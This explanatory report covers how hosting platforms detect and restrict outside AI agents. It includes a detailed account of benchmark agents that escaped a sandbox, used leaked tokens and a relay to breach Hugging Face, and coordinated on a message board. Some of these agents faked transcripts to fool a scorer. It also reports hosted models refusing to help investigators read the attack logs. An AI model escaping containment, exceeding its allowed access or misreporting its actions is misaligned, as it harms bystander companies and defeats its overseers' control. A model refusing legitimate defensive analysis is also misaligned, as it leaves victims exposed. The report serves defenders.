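# How cloud and model-hosting platforms can detect and throttle autonomous agents run by other companies

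## What a platform can see of an agent and how it can respond

Cloud and model-hosting platforms store AI models and datasets, or rent out computers for training and running models. Their users now include AI agents as well as people. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, without a person directing each one. The company or person that runs an agent and is responsible for it is called its operator, and is usually not the platform. Platforms invite some agents and tolerate others, but a few do real damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Fortune (2026) describe how agents running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

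Three kinds of platform matter here. A model hub, of which the Hugging Face Hub is the best known, stores and serves models and datasets. A notebook host, such as Google Colab, runs code on its own machines while the user works in a browser. Colab offers free access to graphics processors (GPUs), according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A serverless GPU provider, such as Modal, runs code on GPUs on demand and bills by use. These categories overlap, since Hugging Face also hosts small applications and Colab also sells computing time.

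What a platform can observe depends heavily on where the agent's code runs. If an agent searches a hub or downloads a dataset from outside, the platform sees only its requests. When the agent's code runs on the platform's own machines, the platform can also monitor the machine, pause it, or cut its network connection.

Some agents run only partly on a platform. In March 2026 Google released a connector that lets any company's agent write and run code in a Colab notebook. *Announcing the Colab MCP Server* (Mew, 2026) recommends it partly because developers may not want an autonomous agent running code on their own hardware. Colab gives them a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. The agent stays on the developer's computer, so Google's machines receive the code but not the instructions that led to it.

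### Three questions about a client

A platform may want to know three things about an unfamiliar client (any program that sends requests or runs code): whether it is automated, whose it is, and whether the platform permits what it is doing. Web security used to answer all three at once with the rule of thumb that bots are bad and humans are good, as Lee and Elmore recall in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*. They work at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web and sells protection against bots.

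A later refinement still partly confused a bot's identity with its permission to act. Akamai, which sells similar protection, describes products that sort bots into "good" or "verified" ones, which identify themselves, and "bad" or "unverified" ones, which detectors catch. Akamai concedes that this classes a new agent with no credentials as bad before it has done anything wrong.

In practice, knowing whether activity is automated or who operates an agent does not settle whether the activity is allowed. Google prohibits password cracking in Colab notebooks even when a person does it by hand, but it allows agents that arrive through its own connector. Akamai describes a properly authenticated shopping agent that someone tricks into buying up sale stock through several accounts. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* similarly notes that attackers can hijack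 an agent that a site has good reason to trust.

Whether a visitor is human or a bot is a poor test of permission, mainly because many agents act for users who have every right to be there and may be paying. A customer pays the same for a training job whether they type the command or tell an agent to submit it. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), there is no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books their own. Control can also pass from person to agent and back within one visit, as Lee and Elmore report from Cloudflare's data.

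Behaviour that used to reveal an attacker has also become ordinary. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, gives the examples of rapid navigation and automated form-filling, both now normal for a shopping agent. His employer, HUMAN Security, sells bot detection and has an interest in the problem looking hard, but his observation also applies to model hubs. A script that fetches two hundred files in a minute may be stealing something or setting up an experiment.

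Cloudflare still calls the ability to detect automation critical, and automation sometimes affects whether a use is permitted, most clearly when a platform offers something for free. According to Google's FAQ, free Colab gives priority to users "actively programming in a notebook" so that students and poorly funded groups get a share of scarce hardware. An agent that keeps a free GPU busy all night defeats that purpose, even if every command it runs is harmless. It is less clear how the rule applies to an agent that programs in the notebook at a student's request, and Google's own connector makes this case likely.

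### Signals, layer by layer

Cloudflare divides what a server learns about a client into three kinds of information: what the client must send, such as its network address; what it chooses to send, such as a name or password; and what the server observes, such as the time of the request. All of it is imprecise because the server does not control the client.

Every request comes with a network address. A data-centre address suggests automation, since people mostly browse from homes, offices and phones. Meta's Muse, for example, is a personal agent that works in a browser on its own virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of Muse requests in a sample from DataDome, another seller of bot protection, came from cloud and content-delivery addresses. Such an address is unusual enough to investigate on a shop's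 website, but it means much less on a model hub, because training clusters and automated build systems fetch models from data centres all day. An agent running on a developer's laptop has the same address as the developer.

Connection and protocol traits can together form a fingerprint, a set of characteristics by which a platform can recognise a client that has not identified itself. Before a page loads, client and server agree on encryption through a protocol named TLS, and the client's opening message lists the ciphers it supports in an order that varies between software libraries. The request then carries headers, which are short lines of information about the client. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that the TLS traits of Claude's and Gemini's browsing agents were almost purely those of Chrome. The headers were more revealing, as AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT left Accept-Language,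 the line in which a browser states its user's preferred languages, out of nearly all their requests.

Agents that work from a command line or a code editor look different. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) set up a small documentation site, gave nine coding agents the same prompt to fetch a page from it, and recorded what reached the server in three trials of each. Only Aider used its own name in the user-agent string, the unverified line that identifies a client's software. Claude Code appeared as "axios", a common JavaScript library for web requests, and Cline and Junie appeared as "curl", a download tool that comes with most operating systems.

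A hub that sees "axios" can therefore identify only the library that made the request, which thousands of unrelated programs also use. The pattern of requests narrows the possibilities a little. Cline sent four requests per prompt, including a search for machine-readable descriptions of the site's API, while Claude Code sent one. These patterns held across all three trials, but Borysenko tested a single open site with no login or rate limits, and warns against treating the results as universal.

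Browser behaviour is the layer that vendors currently promote most. *Introducing Precursor* (Elmore and Wolters) describes a Cloudflare product that adds a script to each page and records pointer movement, typing rhythm and changes of focus over a whole session. It checks these signals against one another, for example whether keystrokes occur only while a text field is active. People move a mouse in arcs, overshoot and correct themselves. In a demonstration in HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026), ChatGPT's agent had to click five boxes scattered over a page. Its pointer travelled between them in perfectly straight lines, at coordinates that were nearly all multiples of a quarter of a pixel. The demonstration covers only one agent on one task, and a vendor chose it, but controlled experiments such as the one in *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) support the general idea that behaviour distinguishes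 agents from people.

Cloud and model-hosting platforms often lack this layer, because command-line and API traffic involves no mouse, no scrolling and no page in which a script could run. (An API is the interface through which programs use a service.) Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* that requests to APIs and server-side services may never run the detection code. Of Borysenko's nine agents, only Aider and OpenCode used a full browser engine that runs a page's scripts. Notebook hosts were a partial exception because their users worked in a browser, but in June 2026 Google released a command-line version of Colab that any agent with a terminal can use.

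A platform can still see an account's history and payment details when an agent moves to the command line. A program that uses an API normally sends an access token, a secret string that lets it act as a given account. The token links each request to everything the platform knows about that account, including its age, its past use and the card that pays for it. Colab, for example, exempts users with a positive balance of paid compute units from several restrictions that apply to free accounts.

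The account identifies a customer but gives little evidence of whether the customer or an agent is using it. A thief with a stolen token looks like the customer, so a login from an unexpected country deserves attention. New accounts can also be easy to create. The 2024 version of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* forbids using several accounts to get around Colab's limits, which suggests that some people try.

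With tenants, the platform can also see the processes on the machine, the use of its processors, and egress, the network traffic that leaves it. Colab warns users who have reserved a GPU but are not using it. It also commonly ends free sessions in which users bypass the notebook to run a separate web interface for generating content. Egress matters because several kinds of abuse need an outside connection. marimo's *molab restrictions on use* (2026), the rules of another notebook host, forbid users from connecting to remote proxies or exposing the host's machines to outside traffic.

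No single measurement is enough to identify abuse. A cryptocurrency miner and a legitimate training run both keep a GPU fully busy for hours, so the host needs the process name or the destination of its traffic to tell them apart. Google declines to explain how its detection works because, it says, abusers would exploit the details. Tenant signals also rarely help identify an agent, because a Python script runs the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it. They do help the platform judge whether it permits the activity, which is usually what it most needs to know.

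| Layer | Visitor in a browser | Visitor by command line or API | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whoever connects to control the session |
| Connection and protocol traits | Yes | Yes, but often those of a common library | On the controlling connection |
| Browser behaviour | If the page's script runs | No | Only through a notebook page |
| Account history and payment | If logged in | If the request carries a token | Almost always |
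| Processes, processor use, egress | No | No | Yes |

### How often an alarm is right

A detector that combines these signals can raise more false alarms than correct ones if unwanted agents are rare. Suppose a platform handles 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are unwanted agents. A detector that catches 99% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.1% instead, the false alarms fall to about 100, and roughly half of all alarms are correct.

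If *p* is the share of sessions that are unwanted agents, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in a thousand, *f* must also be about one in a thousand or lower for at least half the alarms to be correct. Catching more of the agents hardly helps, since when *f* is 1%, raising *d* from 99% to 100% raises the proportion only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

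*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) says the data-mining detectors of that period never became workable because their false-alarm rate stayed above about one in a thousand. Current bot detectors may have a much higher rate. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misfired on 7–15% of real traffic. The article does not define the "soft blocks" behind this figure, so it may not be strictly comparable, but at a false-positive rate of 7%, only about 1.4% of the alarms in the example would be right.

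A platform can improve these odds without a better detector by giving flagged sessions a second test. If that test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 98 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about nine in ten are correct. Keeping the errors unrelated is difficult, because a person with an unusual browser behind a company proxy may well fail both tests for the same reason. The platform can also use the original detector where unwanted agents are more common. At a sign-up form where they make up a tenth of sessions, 92% of the sessions it flags are unwanted agents.

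Published traffic figures are a poor guide to the value of *p*. Osmonbekov reports Cloudflare's finding that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports, from Cloudflare's public data, that bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter. Much of the gap is probably because the second figure includes requests for images and scripts, which a person's browser makes after requesting each page and many bots skip.

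Agents proper are a small part of either figure. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN Security's chief executive put them at about 2% of the traffic the company observes. Larger numbers tend to include crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers made half of them. Agent-controlled browsers made only 58.2 million requests in September, the busier of the two months for which Pogorelec gives a figure. All these companies sell bot protection and measure their own networks. Over 95% of the AI traffic that HUMAN Security sees goes to retail, media and travel sites, so it is weak evidence about traffic to a model hub. None of the figures separates unwanted agents from the rest.

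### Responses, from mild to severe

With odds like these, the choice of response matters as much as the detector. The mildest response is to label the client, recording that it appears to be an agent, and whose, without restricting it. A person wrongly labeled as an agent is barely affected, and the labels build up a history that improves later decisions.

Next, a platform can set a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a client may make in a given time. Rate limits work on command-line traffic, and a platform can apply them without deciding whether a client is an agent, though it must decide what counts as one client. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests a second but allows a hundred from an address that many people share. For agents that a site's operator is willing to serve, Lee and Elmore describe a queue that slows them down without turning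 them away.

A challenge requires the client to prove something before it continues. Cloudflare's version runs nearly three billion times a day, usually without the people it checks noticing. In the calculation above, a challenge is a second test, which a wrongly flagged person can pass and carry on. But a legitimate command-line program cannot run a challenge that needs a web page, so an API has to require something else, such as a valid access token.

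A more severe response is to restrict the client by removing a particular ability while keeping the account open. A host might withdraw GPUs, block outbound traffic or stop uploads. Restriction is especially well suited to tenants, because the host controls the machine and can remove the one ability that makes the activity harmful.

A platform can suspend a session or an account, stopping it altogether. Google reserves the right to end some free Colab sessions without warning, and marimo may ban an account without notice. A platform that suspended everyone flagged by the first detector in the example would suspend ten innocent users for every offending agent. Users would lose an afternoon's work at worst if a free session ended, but closing a paying customer's account can take that customer's product offline.

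Last, a platform can revoke credentials, so that a token no longer works for anyone. Hugging Face did this after the July intrusion. Revocation is the right response to a stolen token because the platform can't easily tell the thief from the owner, but it also breaks every legitimate program that uses the token until the owner replaces it.

A platform has to consider how many users a response affects as well as how severe it is. Edwards reports that OpenAI's bots made up about 69% of the AI traffic HUMAN Security observed in 2025, so blocking a single operator can shut out many unrelated users. Akamai argues for acting only against the user who makes an agent misbehave. To do that, the platform must know which user is behind a request, but operators generally do not pass this information on.

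Cloudflare has also proposed deceiving bots. Lee and Elmore point out that a bot that always receives the same refusal can probe a site until it works out the rules. They suggest giving suspected bots random responses, and sending malicious ones into a maze of generated pages or feeding them deliberately false data. This makes sense for a shop that wants to hide its prices from a competitor, but it suits a model hub poorly. Legitimate automated clients need a clear and consistent refusal as a signal to slow down, and a researcher whom the hub wrongly flagged could train a model on false data without finding out.

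## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Modal, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems, using a Modal customer's application as a relay. Hugging Face cut them off about 58 hours after their first malicious dataset worked, and took another week to learn who was running them.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI model must attack a piece of software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes that it meant to isolate from the internet, and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

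### Exposed tokens in May 2026

OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face accounts without permission two months earlier. On 13 May an agent in a training run couldn't find a protein database file it needed, and searched Hugging Face for it with an access token that was already public. People sometimes publish these tokens by accident, for example by leaving them in code they share. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens. They wrote a file to a user's repository at 20:04 UTC, and eleven minutes later asked Hugging Face to create a private dataset. By 20:53 they had a working proxy on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small programs. The proxy fetched web pages and passed them back to the agents. Fifteen minutes later they worked through that proxy to set up another one with a second account.

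All of this went through Hugging Face's normal interfaces, and the company could see which accounts the tokens belonged to and where the requests came from. Because the proxies ran on its machines, it could also see their outgoing traffic. Scripts routinely create datasets and deploy applications, so no single step would have looked suspicious. But it is much less common for a new application to forward requests to arbitrary sites and then deploy another like it under a different person's account.

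OpenAI does not mention any alarm at Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, and the agents were doing unrelated work. But in both cases, agents got in with tokens that anyone could have found.

### From OpenAI's sandbox to Modal

OpenAI had the earliest evidence of trouble, none of which Hugging Face or Modal could have seen. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something probing the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July agents overloaded Artifactory, the server from which the sandboxes downloaded software packages, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)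 describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By 8 July agents had found a way through the rebuilt server to the internet and had begun to leave one another messages in the server's folder names.

On 9 July the agents found an application that a Modal customer had put online for CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking ability. The application compiled and ran code submitted by anyone, without a login. Agents gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated environment in which the application ran, and began routing commands and traffic through it. From then on, much of their traffic to other companies came from a Modal address.

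The accounts disagree about when this started. OpenAI puts the first code execution at 08:30 UTC, while noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 04:01 for the first commands with full control. By either account, the relay had been running for about two days when a malicious dataset reached Hugging Face.

The same day, agents found a leaked password for a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They kept tools, stolen credentials and other data there until 13 July. This account later helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same agents.

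### Valid tokens, then a malicious dataset

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that they gave write access, then posted them to the message board for others to use. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI told the researchers that it had not observed any of these attempts succeed.

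The exposed tokens therefore seem to have given the agents something they could not get by signing up. A hub is well placed to find such tokens because it knows the format of its own tokens and stores the files where these were exposed. Revoking every working token it found in a public file would break some careless users' programs, but any thief could also take those tokens. Scanning its own files would not catch tokens that people expose on other sites.

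While the agents were only using tokens, they looked to Hugging Face like the accounts' owners. Their cloud addresses were unfamiliar, but that is weak evidence of misuse on a model hub. Their behaviour was also restrained. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do. noze counts 1,135 recovered actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July.

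At 04:35 UTC that day, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to mislead Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets so that users can preview them. Three minutes later a worker returned some of its internal settings, including credentials for production systems. By 05:04 these were on the message board. Other agents repeated the method, and Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. At 16:07 a second flaw let an agent run its own commands on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, and within 13 hours of the first command they had administrator-level access to several clusters, groups of machines that the company manages together.

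Hugging Face could observe far more once the agents were running inside its infrastructure without permission, but much of their traffic was still hard to tell from normal use. According to OpenAI, the compromised workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for instructions every five seconds and uploaded their results to it. noze adds that agents used paste sites, a relay on Spaces and more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests. A filter that blocks destinations with a bad reputation would have let all of this traffic through, because these are reputable services with many legitimate users.

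Changes in the machines' behaviour were probably a better signal. A worker that prepares previews would rarely need to read one small file every five seconds or request credentials for other systems. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) also reports 181 enrolments in Hugging Face's private network, each with a random machine name and a new address. noze interprets the 181 as devices the agents could reach, so the number of enrolments is uncertain, but even a few randomly named machines should stand out on a corporate network.

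Volume would have been a poor way to detect the agents. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute, and even Saturday's average was only about five. A request quota might never have been triggered at this pace, although an action is not the same as a request.

On Sunday 12 July, the number of recovered actions fell by half, though Hugging Face had not yet done anything to cause this. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, ended early that day for reasons they could not establish. The remaining agents downloaded private source code shortly after midnight on Monday. Hugging Face's security team then cut their network access. The last action the team recovered is from 14:14 UTC that day.

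### The alert that paged nobody

Several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the attack, and the company uses a language model to sort such signals from the daily noise. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it discovered the attack by correlating these signals. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, likewise says the individual anomalies were just noise until they were connected.

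The main failure was in getting the alert to a person. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's later timeline, the AI triage connected the signals but misjudged their severity, so it did not alert the staff on call. noze, working from the same timeline, says that the signals were not connected at all. ZenML's version fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure and with its remedy, which was to change its alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". Most of the damage happened on a Saturday and Sunday, so weekend cover was presumably part of the problem.

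Going by the times in OpenAI's and Intelliway's accounts, responders paged at an agent's first command on a worker would have had more than six hours to isolate the workers before agents gained administrator rights across the company's clusters. The first command ran at 16:07 on Saturday, and agents reached the shared credential that gave them those rights at 22:43. Someone who had noticed the first leak of credentials, at 04:38, would have had eighteen hours.

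Paging staff more often would also wake them for more false alarms, for the base-rate reasons in the previous section. Elastic, another security vendor, matches each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that it already sells. Those rules may well have fired, but Hugging Face's own rules fired too. The difficulty is choosing the few alarms that justify waking somebody. A reasonable choice would be events that legitimate work rarely produces, such as a worker that handles strangers' files and then uses another system's credentials. Paging on these events should cause few false alarms even though attacks are rare.

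### Hosted models that refused the logs

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had taken. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, reconstructs the whole attack. In an accompanying replay, Hugging Face puts the total at 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 groups.

Much of this information came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. According to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the relay at Modal while fighting the intrusion. They then matched these logs with Hugging Face's own records. Without the relay's logs, Hugging Face would have seen what reached its systems but much less of the agents' preparation.

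Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models. Their safeguards blocked the work, because a request to explain an attack looks much the same whether it comes from an investigator or an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

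The refusals could have left some stolen credentials active, because a platform can only target the credentials it knows were stolen. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they took. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and the rest were found after GLM-5.2 helped recover the key. Hugging Face also replaced credentials more widely as a precaution, which covers some credentials that a search misses but disrupts more services.

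Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they used an OpenAI model to study the agents' records, until OpenAI lifted the restriction for them. Few victims of an attack can get an exemption at short notice. Hugging Face advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own hardware before an attack, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

### How the two companies found the match

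When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose. It thought the system resembled a harness for security research, but could not tell which model it used. It reported the matter to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no operator.

OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the package server. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began to stop the runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

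Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation. Each of these findings might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt that OpenAI was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

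Account records could not have identified the agents' operator, because the Hugging Face tokens, the application on Modal and the storage account all belonged to bystanders who had left something exposed. Tracing the network address led only to Modal. Signed requests would not have helped much either, since a signature identifies an operator only when the agent's traffic carries one, and these agents were sending their traffic through other people's machines.

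Sharing evidence earlier probably would have helped. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July contained no hostnames or account names that other companies could look for in their own records. Victims often withhold such details to avoid warning an attacker, but Hugging Face could have sent them privately to the handful of companies that build very capable models. The hostname alone might have been enough, though it is not clear when Hugging Face found it or whether an outsider could have told that it was OpenAI's.

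The Modal application's connection records could also have included an OpenAI address, because the agents reached the application through OpenAI's package server. Those records would have helped only if Modal or its customer had kept them and handed them over quickly.

OpenAI was in the best position to shorten the delay. Its staff had known since 27 June that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server to get around network limits, and since 5 July that someone had taken the server over. After news that an unidentified agent had attacked Hugging Face, searching OpenAI's outgoing traffic for Hugging Face addresses would have been an obvious check. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

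The delay mattered because Hugging Face had shut the agents out but had not stopped them. On 19 July, six days later, agents in OpenAI's evaluations broke out of a container on the package server and gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. They could have targeted another platform instead. Only the operator could end the runs, which is the main practical reason for a platform to identify the operator.

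### What Modal could have noticed

Modal's part in the incident became public on 28 July. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Axios that a customer had published an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). He told Fortune (2026) that the breach did not involve a flaw in Modal's own systems.

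Modal says in a statement that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents stayed inside one customer's container, and no other customer's work was affected. Modal adds that customers can open a sandbox to visitors without a login, but this is never the default. OpenAI's report and Wijk and colleagues support all the main points.

Agents used a machine in Modal's cloud to attack another company for four days, although Modal is right that nobody broke the isolation between its customers. In its statement, Modal lists monitoring among the controls it offers customers but doesn't mention any alert of its own.

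It would be unreasonable to expect Modal to have recognised the attack from the commands alone. The application existed to run strangers' code, so unfamiliar programs were normal. Its customer was a hacking benchmark, so even an obvious attack tool was poor evidence of abuse. Data volumes would not have helped either. The largest download OpenAI lists for the relay is a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes, which is small for a company whose customers move AI models.

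The container's outbound traffic offered more evidence. OpenAI found that agents used the container to query outside services with exposed credentials, forward requests through short-lived tunnels, and send results to paste sites. On 12 July the agents installed a client for Hugging Face's private network and joined it. Developers do each of these things legitimately, so a rule that applied to every customer would raise many false alarms. But a service that compiles and tests small programs presumably needs few outside connections, and Modal could have compared the container's activity with its past behaviour. A sudden mix of tunnels, paste sites and another company's private network would have justified at least a message to the customer.

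The most reliable warning was available before any agent arrived. An endpoint that requires no login, starts sandboxes for visitors' code, and lets those sandboxes reach the whole internet gives anyone who finds it a free relay, and its provider can check for all three conditions. Modal advises customers to require authentication and limit outbound access to what the application needs. It could enforce part of that advice by blocking outbound traffic by default from any sandbox that anyone can use without logging in, and letting customers allow particular destinations.

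This would inconvenience some people, such as developers whose public demos have to fetch web pages. But the platform would not have to inspect customers' data or judge whether a visitor is an agent. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped here, because the customer was one of the victims.

A provider also has to act quickly when a victim complains. ZenML reports that Hugging Face got the relay shut down with the vendor's cooperation. The sources do not give the time between the first contact and the shutdown, which would be a useful measure of the vendor's response.

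### One attacker or seven hundred

Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. Roughly 95% of the agents were running an unreleased research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, assigned tasks to one another and had conventions for avoiding clashes over shared tools.

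Hugging Face could not have counted the agents from outside, because many of them shared one relay and a small set of tokens, and each new sandbox at the relay started with a new machine name. Blocking a single session, token or address removes only one route, and agents that share a message board can give one another new routes within minutes. To cut off the group, Hugging Face had to close the flaws and replace the credentials that all the agents depended on.

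The published accounts cover different periods and rest on different evidence, so their numbers do not measure the same thing.

| Account | Period | Main evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's timeline | 9–13 July | Its own logs and those from the relay | About 17,600 actions |
| OpenAI | April to July | Internal logs and records of the agents' runs | 41 workers, 14 tokens, four private code repositories |
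| Wijk and colleagues | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack |
| Modal | The use of one customer's application | Its own statement | One customer's container |

Hugging Face's total almost certainly undercounts what the agents did to it. It averages about 25 actions per agent across 700 agents, but most of the transcripts are extremely long. OpenAI also describes agents that reached Hugging Face by other routes, including a public service that takes screenshots of websites. Actions taken through those routes would have left no trace on the relay.

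Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred that they had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI agrees. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution. Hugging Face based its view on the five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, but that evidence fits either motive.

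The accounts also differ on whether agents changed source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. According to OpenAI, agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change, but the branch was deleted before anything became part of the product. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained after the deletion.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details from their text. They did not examine how far the break-in went or how OpenAI responded to it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors. Their agent counts are still the best available because nobody else outside OpenAI has published an analysis of those records.

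Some agents learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests, meant to deceive the scorer. But a platform that asks an operator what its agent did will get an answer based on logs like these, so it should compare that answer with its own logs.

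### Changes since July

Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected clusters and replaced its credentials. According to ZenML, the company also stopped workloads from obtaining cloud credentials from the machine they run on, and gave each cluster its own credentials so that stealing one set does not give access to every cluster. ZenML also lists new critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour, and tools that flag a token when someone uses it from an unexpected place.

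That last measure is the most directly relevant to exposed tokens. How well it works for ordinary users depends on how well the platform can predict where they connect from, which can be hard on a model hub because one user may connect from a laptop, a university cluster and a rented GPU on the same day. It should work very well for the platform's own production credentials, which normally appear only on a known set of machines.

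In its statement, Modal advised customers but announced no change to its platform. OpenAI's plans are the most extensive. It is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems and extending the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The most serious alerts will page staff at any hour, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's new rule about pausing seems more important than its better monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but when a tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced it to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI's plan also specifies who decides when to notify affected companies, but it includes no channel for platforms to ask whether a suspicious agent belongs to OpenAI. Hugging Face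 could have used such a channel on 13 July.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires to its research systems, which are decoys that raise an alarm when accessed. A model hub could plant a private decoy that looks like a set of benchmark solutions, since the agents requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets in May and searched for private ones in July. The decoy would have no legitimate readers, so almost any access to it would indicate a break-in. Honest researchers would never see it, so it could not mislead them, unlike the false data that Cloudflare suggests feeding to bots.

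### Comparable incidents in 2026

Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises a report by the security company Sysdig on an intrusion on 10 May, in which a person deliberately set an agent on a target. The attacker broke into a publicly accessible marimo notebook through a known flaw, and an agent apparently did the rest. It took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them from 11 different network addresses, and copied a database in under an hour. At that speed, even an alert within minutes leaves responders little time, and a rate limit on each address would have counted only a fraction of the activity. Zero Hunt is a secondary source with a security product to promote, but the steps it describes closely resemble those at Hugging Face: an exposed service, stolen credentials, and movement to other systems.

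The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case closer to OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that this incident and another involving the security-testing company Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If so, platforms should expect more agents that have escaped from a test without their operators knowing yet.

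## Experiments that tell browsing agents from people

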